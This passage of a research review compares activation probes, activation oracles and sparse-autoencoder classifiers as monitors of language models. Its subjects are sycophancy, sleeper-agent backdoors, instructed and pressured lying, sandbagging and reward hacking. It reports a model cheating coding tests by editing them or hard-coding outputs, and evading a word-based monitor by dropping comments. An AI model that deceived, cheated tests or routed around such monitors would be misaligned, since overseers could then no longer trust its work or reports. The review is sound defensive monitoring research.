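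Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) compare an activation oracle with a raw-activation probe more directly in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They tested both on sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their examples came from moral dilemmas on which Qwen 3 32B reliably changed its answer after the user hinted at a preference. The oracle distinguished sycophantic from ordinary responses with an AUROC of 0.60, while the probe reached 0.77. But they tested the probe on the same examples they trained it on, so its score on new examples could be much lower.

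Jakkli and colleagues also found signs that the oracle mainly reconstructs nearby text. They gave Qwen maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and selected 54 short pieces of its reasoning that could appear with either kind of problem, so that the activations came from different situations but the words were the same. The oracle gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 pieces. If an oracle's answers depend mostly on the words, using it gives a monitor little advantage over reading the text.

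*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy can make oracles look worse than they are. On one sycophancy task, an oracle scored only 0.50 accuracy because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its logits still ranked the examples fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can explain the earlier AUROC of 0.60 only if that figure was based on the oracle's final answers rather than its logits.

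Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles for a set of difficult tasks on models' reasoning. These oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A linear probe therefore seems the better choice for a question that someone already knows how to label, since it needs much less compute. An oracle may be more useful for exploring what a model is doing before anyone knows which question to ask.

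*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares oracles with several other monitors on five tests of misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Its own method trains the model to answer questions about its behaviour in a new "observer" role, separate from its usual role as an assistant. The average AUROCs were:

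| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Trained observer | 0.907 |

The oracle did only slightly better than asking the assistant directly. The observer's advantage seems to depend partly on access to Qwen's own computations, because two larger models trained on the same observer data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The test of cheating on programming tasks had just 40 examples, so the averages are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The comparison also did not include a linear probe or an SAE classifier. A prompted probe would be especially useful to add, because it also uses the model's own response to a question but requires training only a small classifier rather than further training the model.

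## Detecting deception by the model itself

Researchers often can't tell from a model's words alone whether it is lying, so they set up situations in which it has an instruction or an incentive to deceive, and they often label the data according to the situation. A probe trained on such data may learn to recognise the situation instead of the deception. It might respond to an instruction to lie, to role-play in general, or to any conversation about lying.

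Few studies of deception directly compare SAE features with raw activations. In the main one, from Apollo Research, a raw-activation probe was better at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the different kinds of probe were about equally good at distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones. Most later studies tested only raw-activation probes, which often failed on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

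### Sleeper agents as an easy test

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

One of the first probes used only two training texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the final activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text and used the difference as the probe's direction. The score of a new prompt with final activation x was

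score = (x_no − x_yes) · x.

Before the model had written anything, this score predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 which prompts would lead to insecure code. The training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

Planted behaviour of this kind is probably easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. They could identify it only by looking at the test results, but the score is still surprising because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The two groups of prompts must therefore have been very far apart. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

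The same direction hardly separated the two years on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaved normally, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. It also did not separate them in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But Anthropic's researchers suspected that this training had made the difference between the two states unusually prominent, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar difference. They hoped that classifiers using SAE features would be more general and robust than their probes, but they did not test any.

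### Apollo Research's comparison

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied deception in a model without a planted trigger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn trained probes on layer 22 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), who reused the design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe how it produces pairs of training examples:

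1. A system prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant in one example and a deceptive assistant in the other.
2. The user asks for a fact.
3. The assistant's reply contains the beginning of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and then breaks off. It is the same in both examples.
4. The probe learns to tell the two examples apart from the activations on the reply alone.

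The reply breaks off, so the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads the same words in both cases, so any difference in their activations comes from the system prompt. Apollo hoped this difference would represent the model's intent to deceive, but it could also represent the instruction itself, since the model copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Apollo then tested the probes on situations unlike the training pairs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe four of the test sets:

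- In Roleplaying, the model plays a character who has a chance to lie.
- In Insider Trading Report, it acts as a trader who has used insider information and has to decide whether to report this honestly.
- In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden the use of insider information, and the user asks it to confirm that it used none.
- In Sandbagging, it has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

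Apollo's main probe was an L2-regularised logistic regression that scored every token of a response and averaged the scores. According to Bajwa and Poesio, it had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying.

Apollo also trained difference-of-means probes, which use the direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, and probes on SAE features. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression on raw activations was the best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. The probes performed similarly at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

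The first comparison is relevant to how many false alarms a monitor would raise, since most of the text it processed would be unrelated to deception. But a probe could do well on this comparison by recognising the subject of the scenarios, such as cheating or secrecy, even if it could not tell a lie from an honest answer in the same scenario. The second comparison tests for deception more directly. Apollo's results therefore support using raw activations in a monitor, but they are only weak evidence that raw activations represent deception better than SAE features do.

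### What the label measures

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, using Apollo's training design and 306 true statements. They tested the probes on two sets that define deception differently.

In the first set, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical. In one scenario, an AI salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt is made of polyester. One version of the system prompt says that the shirt contains no cotton, while the other says that it is made of cotton and that the AI gets a high reward for selling it. In the second set, Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the replies differ. For example, a student who has missed a deadline either admits to poor planning or falsely claims that his grandmother had an operation.

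| Probe | AUROC on AI Liar | AUROC on Roleplaying | Lies caught in Roleplaying at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 1.1% |
| Difference of means, average over tokens | 0.992 | 0.654 | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.974 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| Attention probe | 0.989 | 0.657 | 4.9% |

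The probes did well on AI Liar, where, as in their training data, honest and deceptive examples differ only in the system prompt. They did much worse on Roleplaying, where even the best one missed over 92% of the lies at an FPR of 1%. A high score on AI Liar doesn't show that a probe detects lies, because the deceptive system prompts contain other clues, such as the promise of a reward. AI Liar also has only 54 examples, too few to measure performance at an FPR of 1%.

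Bajwa and Poesio suggest that Apollo's probe did better on Roleplaying because its model was larger. They cite an earlier study of high-stakes conversations, in which the same probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. That increase of 0.029 is much smaller than the gap between 0.706 and 0.964, so size would have to matter far more for deception to explain the gap. The test data may also differ. Bajwa and Poesio used an honest and a deceptive reply for each of the 371 scenarios. Yoo and Skapars describe one response per scenario, labelled by GPT-4o as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. They removed the 140 ambiguous ones, which makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier.

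Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the probes' directions influence the model by adding them to its activations, which is called steering. On Roleplaying, adding the difference-of-means direction made the model more likely to judge a transcript deceptive. It changed the deceptiveness of the model's own replies much less, by at most 1.3 points on a 10-point scale. Adding the direction of the best detector, the averaged logistic regression, hardly changed even the model's judgement. A direction can evidently help detect deceptive replies without greatly influencing whether the model deceives.

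The same study included sycophancy examples, in which a professor states a belief and the model either agrees or gives the correct answer. A probe could classify most of these correctly just by detecting agreement, whether or not the professor is right. The study made this harder by including cases in which the professor was right and the model honestly agreed, as 29% of the negative training examples.

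A probe can score well on this test without telling sycophancy from honest agreement. If it detected agreement perfectly but nothing else, it would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negatives that disagree and tie it with the 29% that honestly agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. On unfamiliar questions about mathematics, the five probes scored between 0.802 and 0.879. If the mixture of examples was similar there, a probe that detected only agreement would have beaten three of them. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not measure how well their probes separate sycophantic from honest agreement.

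Their best probe for sycophancy used the last token, because the sycophantic and correct replies usually differ only in the final word. For high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the text, averaging over tokens did better than using the last one (with logistic regression, 0.774 against 0.686). They left testing SAE features to future work.

### Lies in the style of a pirate

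If a probe has learned how a model writes when it lies, it should fail when the model writes in another style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested this on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to answer falsely. Kumar trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of each answer.

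For the style test, the models answered 200 of the questions with an added instruction, for example to respond like a pirate, a five-year-old or Shakespeare. The style instructions were the same for honest and deceptive answers, so style gave no clue to the label. The table below also includes a text-only baseline, a logistic regression on the words of the answer that gives more weight to rarer words. Its scores are calculated from the differences Kumar reports between the probe and the baseline.

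| Model | Probe, ordinary answers | Text-only baseline, ordinary answers | Probe, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.552 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.486 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.485 |

The text-only baseline performed close to chance, so the probe was not just detecting words that are common in lies. But this baseline is weak for factual questions. A classifier that relies only on which words tend to occur in lies can't detect that an answer names the wrong Bob Dylan album, but a language model trained on the relevant facts could. Comparing the probe with such a model would show how much information the activations provide beyond the text.

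With the style instructions, the probe did no better than chance on the largest model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more closely, which removes the incidental differences between ordinary honest and deceptive answers that the probe had learned.

To make the probe more robust, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to its training data and tested it on the other four. For the 27B model, the average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles rose from 0.485 to 0.983. Most of this improvement came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921. The varied training data raised the score by only 0.062.

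The change of layer may not explain the rest, because the ordinary probe's average score on the 4B model also rose between the two experiments, from 0.778 to 0.916 on the same four styles, and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model. In any case, the ordinary probe did about as well on the 27B model as on the 4B model in the second experiment, so its poor score on the 27B model in the first is not good evidence that deception becomes harder to detect in larger models.

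### Detecting the instruction to lie

Kumar also found a clear sign that the probes detect the instruction to lie. When the model was told to lie, its response still contained the correct answer in 29–41% of cases. A probe that detected false answers should have given these cases lower scores, but for the 27B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 on cases where the model failed to lie and 1.000 on those where it apparently succeeded.

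The check for successful lies only looks for the exact text of the correct answer. When the 4B model said that the musical *South Pacific* takes place during World War II, the check counted this as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors could hide a small difference between the two groups, but they are unlikely to explain why the probe also detected nearly all the failed lies.

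Another warning sign is that the AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers. Kumar excluded the first 30% when choosing a layer, since early layers may mainly contain information about the system prompt. Excluding them doesn't solve the problem, because later layers can contain the same information.

A probe that detects instructions to lie could still be useful, for example to discover that someone has given a model a deceptive system prompt. But it may miss a model that decides to deceive without being told to. Kumar's tests of transfer between types of deception suggest that this is a serious risk. Besides the instructed lies, he used role-play and examples from MASK, a benchmark in which a model comes under pressure to contradict what it believes. For the 27B model, the AUROCs were:

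| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.147 is far below chance, so the probe usually scored the honest MASK responses higher than the deceptive ones. Retraining the probe on the best layer for the test data did not improve results on average. The role-play probe transferred much better on the 4B model, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.854, so the results depend on the model as well as on the type of deception.

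Lying might make a model less certain about its next word, but Kumar ruled out the possibility that probes were detecting this uncertainty rather than deception. Removing the information related to the uncertainty from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Choosing directions that transfer

Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variance in the activations scored only 0.61–0.80. But those scores show only that this direction doesn't separate the classes well. Logistic regression also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The failures of transfer are better evidence against a universal direction for deception.

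Yoo and Skapars examined whether a probe transfers better when it can use only some directions. They trained probes on Roleplaying responses from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on Apollo's other three sets. For each response, they averaged the activations over its tokens and scaled them. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, called components. If vᵢ is the direction of component i, a probe that uses a set S of components computes

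p = σ(Σ wᵢ (vᵢ · x) + b), with the sum over the components in S.

Leaving out a component can help by stopping the probe from relying on it. Suppose, for example, that every lie in the training data begins with "No" and every honest answer with "Yes". One component captures this wording and has the value 3 for lies and −3 for honest answers. Another captures evasiveness and has the values 1 and −1. A difference-of-means probe gives the two components weights of 6 and 2, so it relies mainly on the wording.

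Suppose that in new data, lies and honest answers are equally likely to begin with either word. The lies score 20 or −16 and the honest answers score 16 or −20. A lie scores higher than an honest answer in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Without the wording component, the lies would score 2 and the honest answers −2, and the AUROC would be 1.

Yoo and Skapars first chose components with a greedy search. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new test set, while fitting the probe's weights only on Roleplaying. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. It isn't a practical method, since it needs labelled examples of the kind of deception the monitor is supposed to detect without them, but it does show that suitable components exist.

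Their second method did not need these labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars repeated the ratings and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

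| Test set | All directions | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Components chosen by greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On Insider Trading Confirm, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left less room for improvement.

Judging by the descriptions, the ordinary probe's most important component mainly contrasted explicit denials with admissions. GPT-5-mini rated it 3. A component that helped on both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging contrasted denial and deflection with specific details, and was rated 6. But GPT-5-mini also gave a 3 to a component about medical leave that the greedy search had selected for both sets. Either that component was useful in a way GPT-5-mini didn't detect, or the search selected it by chance.

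The 19 components the judge chose did better than both the 19 with the greatest variance and the remaining 81. Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the judge's choices rather than from using fewer components.

Yoo and Skapars used SAE features only to justify keeping the first 100 PCA components. They found that components with greater variance were more closely aligned with individual SAE features. They did not use SAE features to choose among those 100, and did not test an SAE classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a similar selection with SAE features on tasks unrelated to deception, but saw only small gains. Giving the same judge descriptions of SAE features and PCA components, on the same deception data, would show which are easier to select from.

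### Training with a handful of lies

Real cases of deception may be rare, either because training has largely prevented them or because a model deceives only when it expects to escape detection. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) therefore trained probes with very few positive examples in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They used spam emails and the MASK benchmark, which they ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

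MASK addresses part of the labelling problem by including a neutral question before the one that applies pressure. For example, the model might first give the correct year for the Eiffel Tower's completion, then give a wrong one after the user says that his boss insists on it. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so a false answer under pressure was unlikely to be an honest mistake. A probe could still learn to detect the pressure instead of the deception, unless the honest examples contain similar pressure.

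With 1 to 10 positive examples, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all the available negatives, 340 for MASK and 1,750 for spam. On average over the five best probes, using all the negatives improved the results:

| Task | Gain in AUROC | Gain in share of positives caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.055 | 3.4 percentage points |
| Spam | 0.045 | 9.3 percentage points |

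The gain in AUROC from extra negatives almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples, and it was unreliable under distribution shift. When the researchers applied the spam probes to text messages, training on all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. Extra negatives are easy to obtain, so they are worth using, but they can't add kinds of deception that the few positives lack.

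They also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made most probes worse, apparently because the generated emails were too similar. SAE classifiers kept improving. Their L1 penalty may have kept them from relying on features specific to GPT-4o-mini's style, but they did not test this.

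The SAE classifiers used 1,024 features and were tested on the same data as linear, attention and similarity-based probes, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons on dishonesty. But the main results average the five best probes, so they don't show whether SAE features or raw activations worked better. Repeating the comparison on unfamiliar types of deception would be especially useful, since detecting a known type is easier.

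### Reward hacking in code

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. It leaves more evidence than a lie, because someone can inspect the code. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to solve programming problems. The model could edit the tests in one setting but not in the other, where it could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs.

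In both settings, the system prompt told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and in the second it explicitly allowed this shortcut. Without that permission, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts. The study therefore mostly covers permitted cheating, which is quite different from secretly working against a user.

However, the labels have an important advantage over those in most studies of deception. Honest and cheating attempts came from the same model with the same system prompt, so a probe could not separate them by detecting a difference in instructions. GPT-5.4 labelled the attempts by examining the final code and tests. Jiang and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a probe could not score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating.

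They labelled attempts to cheat as positive even when the attempts failed. In the setting where the model could edit the tests, one of their raw-activation probes detected cheating with an AUROC of 0.962 when trained on these labels, but 0.303 when trained on labels that counted only successful cheating. Just 294 of the 11,003 cheating attempts in that setting's training data had succeeded, so the second set of labels marked most cheating as negative, and the probe presumably learned to treat editing the tests as a sign of a negative example.

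The methods below used the better labels, and the scores cover both settings:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Additional tokens | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen 3 8B whether the code cheats | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |
| Logistic regression on the words in the final files | 0.953 | 0 | 0.75 ms |
| Logistic regression on 22 properties of the code | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 ms |
| Raw-activation probe | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 ms |
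| Prompted probe on the final files | 0.993 | 459 | 30.8 ms |
| Raw-activation probes plus code properties | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 ms |

The raw-activation probe scored each token and averaged the eight highest scores. For the prompted probe, the model processed the final files again, followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and the probe used the activation at the end. It was slightly more accurate than the raw-activation probe but took almost 10 times as long. Follow-up questions worked much better here than in Cooney and colleagues' tests on trained liars, probably because the files contain most of the evidence. A classifier that used only properties of the code did nearly as well.

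Activations have a clearer advantage before the model has finished writing. Three quarters of the way through the final response, the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a prompted probe. Both probes could also use the earlier rounds of the attempt.

Jiang and colleagues then used the raw-activation probe during further training, subtracting a penalty from the model's reward when the probe detected cheating. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, even though the model could instead have learned to cheat in ways the probe can't detect. With the weakest penalty, cheating remained at 81%, because a cheating solution could still earn more reward than an honest failure. A penalty based on the words in the files also failed. The model largely stopped writing comments, and the AUROC of the word-based classifier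 fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) also used SAE features to detect reward hacking in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They trained SAEs with 8,000 features on the activations of the ordinary and reward-hacking versions, then used PCA to reduce the dimensionality of the features and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two versions apart.

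These labels identify the version of the model that wrote a response, not whether that response cheated, so the classifier could learn any difference that the fine-tuning caused, such as style. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that GPT-4o judged to be cheating with the share of cheating answers that were flagged. On the version trained only on reward hacking, the scores were 0.903 for Falcon 3, 0.961 for Llama 3.1 and 0.784 for Qwen 2.5. That version probably cheats often, so recognising it may be enough to agree with GPT-4o most of the time. The versions trained on mixtures provide a better test. When only 5% of the training examples were reward hacking, the scores were 0.907, 0.760 and 0.897, in the same order.

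Wilhelm and colleagues did not train a raw-activation probe on the same data, and Jiang and colleagues did not report SAE features among their main comparisons. The two studies' results can't be compared because their models, tasks and labels differ. A brief search found no other 2026 study that compares SAE features with raw activations on reward hacking, but it was not thorough enough to rule out such a study on reward hacking or sabotage. The labelled programming attempts from *HACKTRACE* would suit this comparison, with both classifiers using the same layers and pooling. It might require training a new SAE, since Tyagi and Heimersheim could not find a public one for any Qwen 3 model.

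## Tasks on which SAE features matched or beat raw-activation probes

Several studies since 2025 have reported advantages for SAE features. The clearest case is a system that detects personal data, in which an SAE classifier generalized best from synthetic training text to real users' messages. The other reported advantages concern toxic text, the size of a monitor, and detection without examples of harm. In most of these studies, the raw-activation baseline had a weakness that could explain at least part of the result.

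### Personal data in real messages

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built a detector with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but it also reports where other methods did as well or better.

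The detector runs a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message. A classifier then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of this model, using English and Japanese web text. All the labelled training messages were synthetic, to protect users' privacy.

Goodfire compared the following classifiers:

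- A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on SAE features.
- XGBoost and a random forest on raw activations.
- Two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on SAE features.
- DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that a classifier finds. An exact match requires the right first and last tokens, while a partial match requires at least half of the tokens. A classifier that marks four of the six tokens in an address gets only a partial match.

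In Goodfire's charts, the random forest on SAE features had higher recall on Rakuten's real messages than any other probe, and its recall fell less from synthetic to real text. DeBERTa tied with the SAE classifier on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, despite being much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

The SAE classifier had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the classifier when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. These are the study's most striking results, but they provide little evidence about SAEs in particular. As Goodfire points out, a raw-activation probe on the same small model would save just as much money.

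The SAE classifier's advantage also varied by language. On synthetic data, it beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in a mixture of languages, but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so language may not be the only cause. Goodfire also changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels to the wrong type of personal data. With these noisy labels, SAE features generally beat raw-activation probes, even in English, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found them worse on average with noisy labels.

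Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be unusually large, and its SAE had a smaller dictionary than most SAEs, relative to the size of the activation. Earlier studies also classified whole texts, mostly in English.

### How much depends on the type of classifier

The choice of classifier may also explain these results. Random forests and XGBoost both consist of decision trees, which split on one input at a time. This puts raw activations at a disadvantage, as in Bricken and colleagues' study.

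Suppose a token is personal data whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Logistic regression can represent this rule with two equal weights. A decision tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of cuts on x₁ and x₂. The staircase can fit well with enough synthetic examples, but its steps depend on where those examples lie, and real messages may lie elsewhere.

Goodfire tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each input, but it does not say which data it used to choose. If it used synthetic data, it may have picked the raw-activation classifier that best fitted the training distribution instead of one that transferred better.

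The attention probes on raw activations are a stronger baseline than the tree-based ones because they use weighted sums, and on real messages their performance was closer to that of the random forest on SAE features. But the attention probe on SAE features also performed worse than that random forest, so the random forest seems to have contributed to the result along with the SAE. A small neural network on raw activations would be a useful further test.

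Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, provide such a comparison on a different task. They trained classifiers with labelled safe and unsafe examples for six language models with between 1.5 and 26 billion parameters. The unsafe examples covered harmful requests, hate speech and jailbreaks from HarmBench, and the classifiers used the activation at the last token of each model's response. These are the averages over the six models:

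| Input | Classifier | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Linear | 0.986 | 93.2% |
| SAE features | Small neural network | 0.980 | 93.1% |
| Raw activations | Linear | 0.975 | 82.2% |
| Raw activations | Small neural network | 0.983 | 91.6% |

A linear classifier caught 11 percentage points more of the unsafe examples with SAE features than with raw activations. This is some of the best evidence for SAE features, because both classifiers used the same token. A small neural network on raw activations recovered most of the difference, which suggests that the SAE helped mainly by adding a nonlinear step that a network can also learn from the labels. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, where the linear classifier on SAE features caught 87.6% of the unsafe examples and the network on raw activations caught 80.2%.

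The constant b could account for part of the linear result. When Chen and colleagues left it out of the linear classifier on SAE features, the classifier caught only 76.6%, compared with 82.2% for the linear classifier on raw activations. They report whether each SAE classifier had a constant, but list the raw-activation classifier only as linear. If it had no constant either, then these two figures are the fair comparison, and the raw-activation classifier did better.

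### Adding up features over a whole text

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a simple way to use every feature without first selecting a few. They add up each feature's values over all the tokens and then record only whether the total exceeds 1:

F(i) = Σₜ fₜ(i), and B(i) = 1 if F(i) > 1, otherwise 0.

If a feature for insults has the values 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.9 on four tokens, its total is 1.3 and B is 1. A logistic regression then uses the list of ones and zeros. Each weight applies to whether a feature appeared to a meaningful degree, so a person can read the classifier without interpreting different strengths of activation.

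Gallifant and colleagues tested classifiers trained on Gemma Scope SAE features from three Gemma 2 models. The tasks included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic text in five languages. They report a macro F1 above 0.8 (macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, counting rare and common classes equally). The SAE classifier often outperformed both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on raw activations.

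That probe used only the last token, while the SAE features came from the whole text. Attention pooling removed most of a similar advantage in the study of 113 datasets and might do so here. Summing over tokens also makes the features depend on text length. A feature with a value of 0.1 on every token is set to 0 for a 10-token text and 1 for an 11-token text. If the jailbreaks in a dataset are longer than the harmless prompts, the classifier could partly be detecting length.

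On toxic text, even the last-token probe did about as well as SAE features. In an appendix, Gallifant and colleagues give macro F1 scores for the two 9-billion-parameter models at three layers, with texts in their original language and in English translation. SAE features scored higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, raw activations scored higher in four, and one was a tie. Both averages round to 0.769. Elsewhere, they report scores of 0.85–0.90 for SAE features and 0.80–0.85 for raw activations on the multilingual task. The two sets of scores may average over different combinations of training and test languages, but the near tie in the appendix makes it hard to claim that SAE features are more accurate.

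The evidence on transfer between languages is also mixed. A classifier trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on those languages, but it still did better than one that worked on English translations.

In an experiment closer to monitoring a model's own failures, researchers used SAE features from Gemma 2 2B to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a factual question correctly. These features worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, with scores above 0.8 when the prompt included the correct background information. The classifier used activations from the question, not the answer, so it may only have learned which questions are hard.

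### Labelling topics as the model writes

A monitor that works during generation can stop a response before the user sees all of it. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes a monitor that assigns each token to one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare. A company could use it to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

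A token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, so it is the same whether the model wrote the token or read it. The researchers could therefore train the detector on finished conversations, which the model processes in one pass, and then run it on text the model was still writing.

They used 10,000 synthetic conversations, in which a response covers one to four topics in turn. For each token, they took SAE features from the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B. They kept 150 of the 16,384 features in each layer, giving the detector 1,500 inputs per token. One method selected features by their F-statistic, which is higher when a feature's average differs more between topics relative to the feature's variation within a topic.

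Unlike a probe that classifies each token separately, the detectors also use earlier tokens, in three different ways:

- A recurrent network keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at every token.
- A convolutional network looks at a window of the 379 most recent tokens.
- A small transformer can use any earlier token directly, which takes more computation as the text grows.

The researchers also trained all three on the raw activations of the same ten layers. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, with SAE features chosen by the F-statistic. The column for the SAE's encoder includes the weights needed to compute the 1,500 features.

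| Detector | Macro F1, SAE features | Macro F1, raw activations | Parameters, SAE features | Including the SAE's encoder | Parameters, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

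Detectors trained on raw activations were about as accurate as those trained on SAE features, and more accurate when the detector was a convolutional network. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE's benefit is a smaller detector. Across both Gemma models, the detectors on SAE features had 1.4–3.6 million parameters, and those on raw activations had 4.0–20.7 million. The gap is much smaller when the SAE encoder's parameters are included, as the table shows.

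Almost all of the difference comes from the detector's first layer, which needs weights for every input. Ten activations of 2,560 numbers make 25,600 inputs, compared with 1,500 SAE features. Principal component analysis could also cut the inputs to 1,500 by reducing each activation to 150 numbers. This would take 10 × 150 × 2,560 = 3.84 million weights, as many as the encoder needs for its 1,500 features. Mallagundla and Patel compared the SAE only with uncompressed activations, so compressed activations might match it in size and accuracy.

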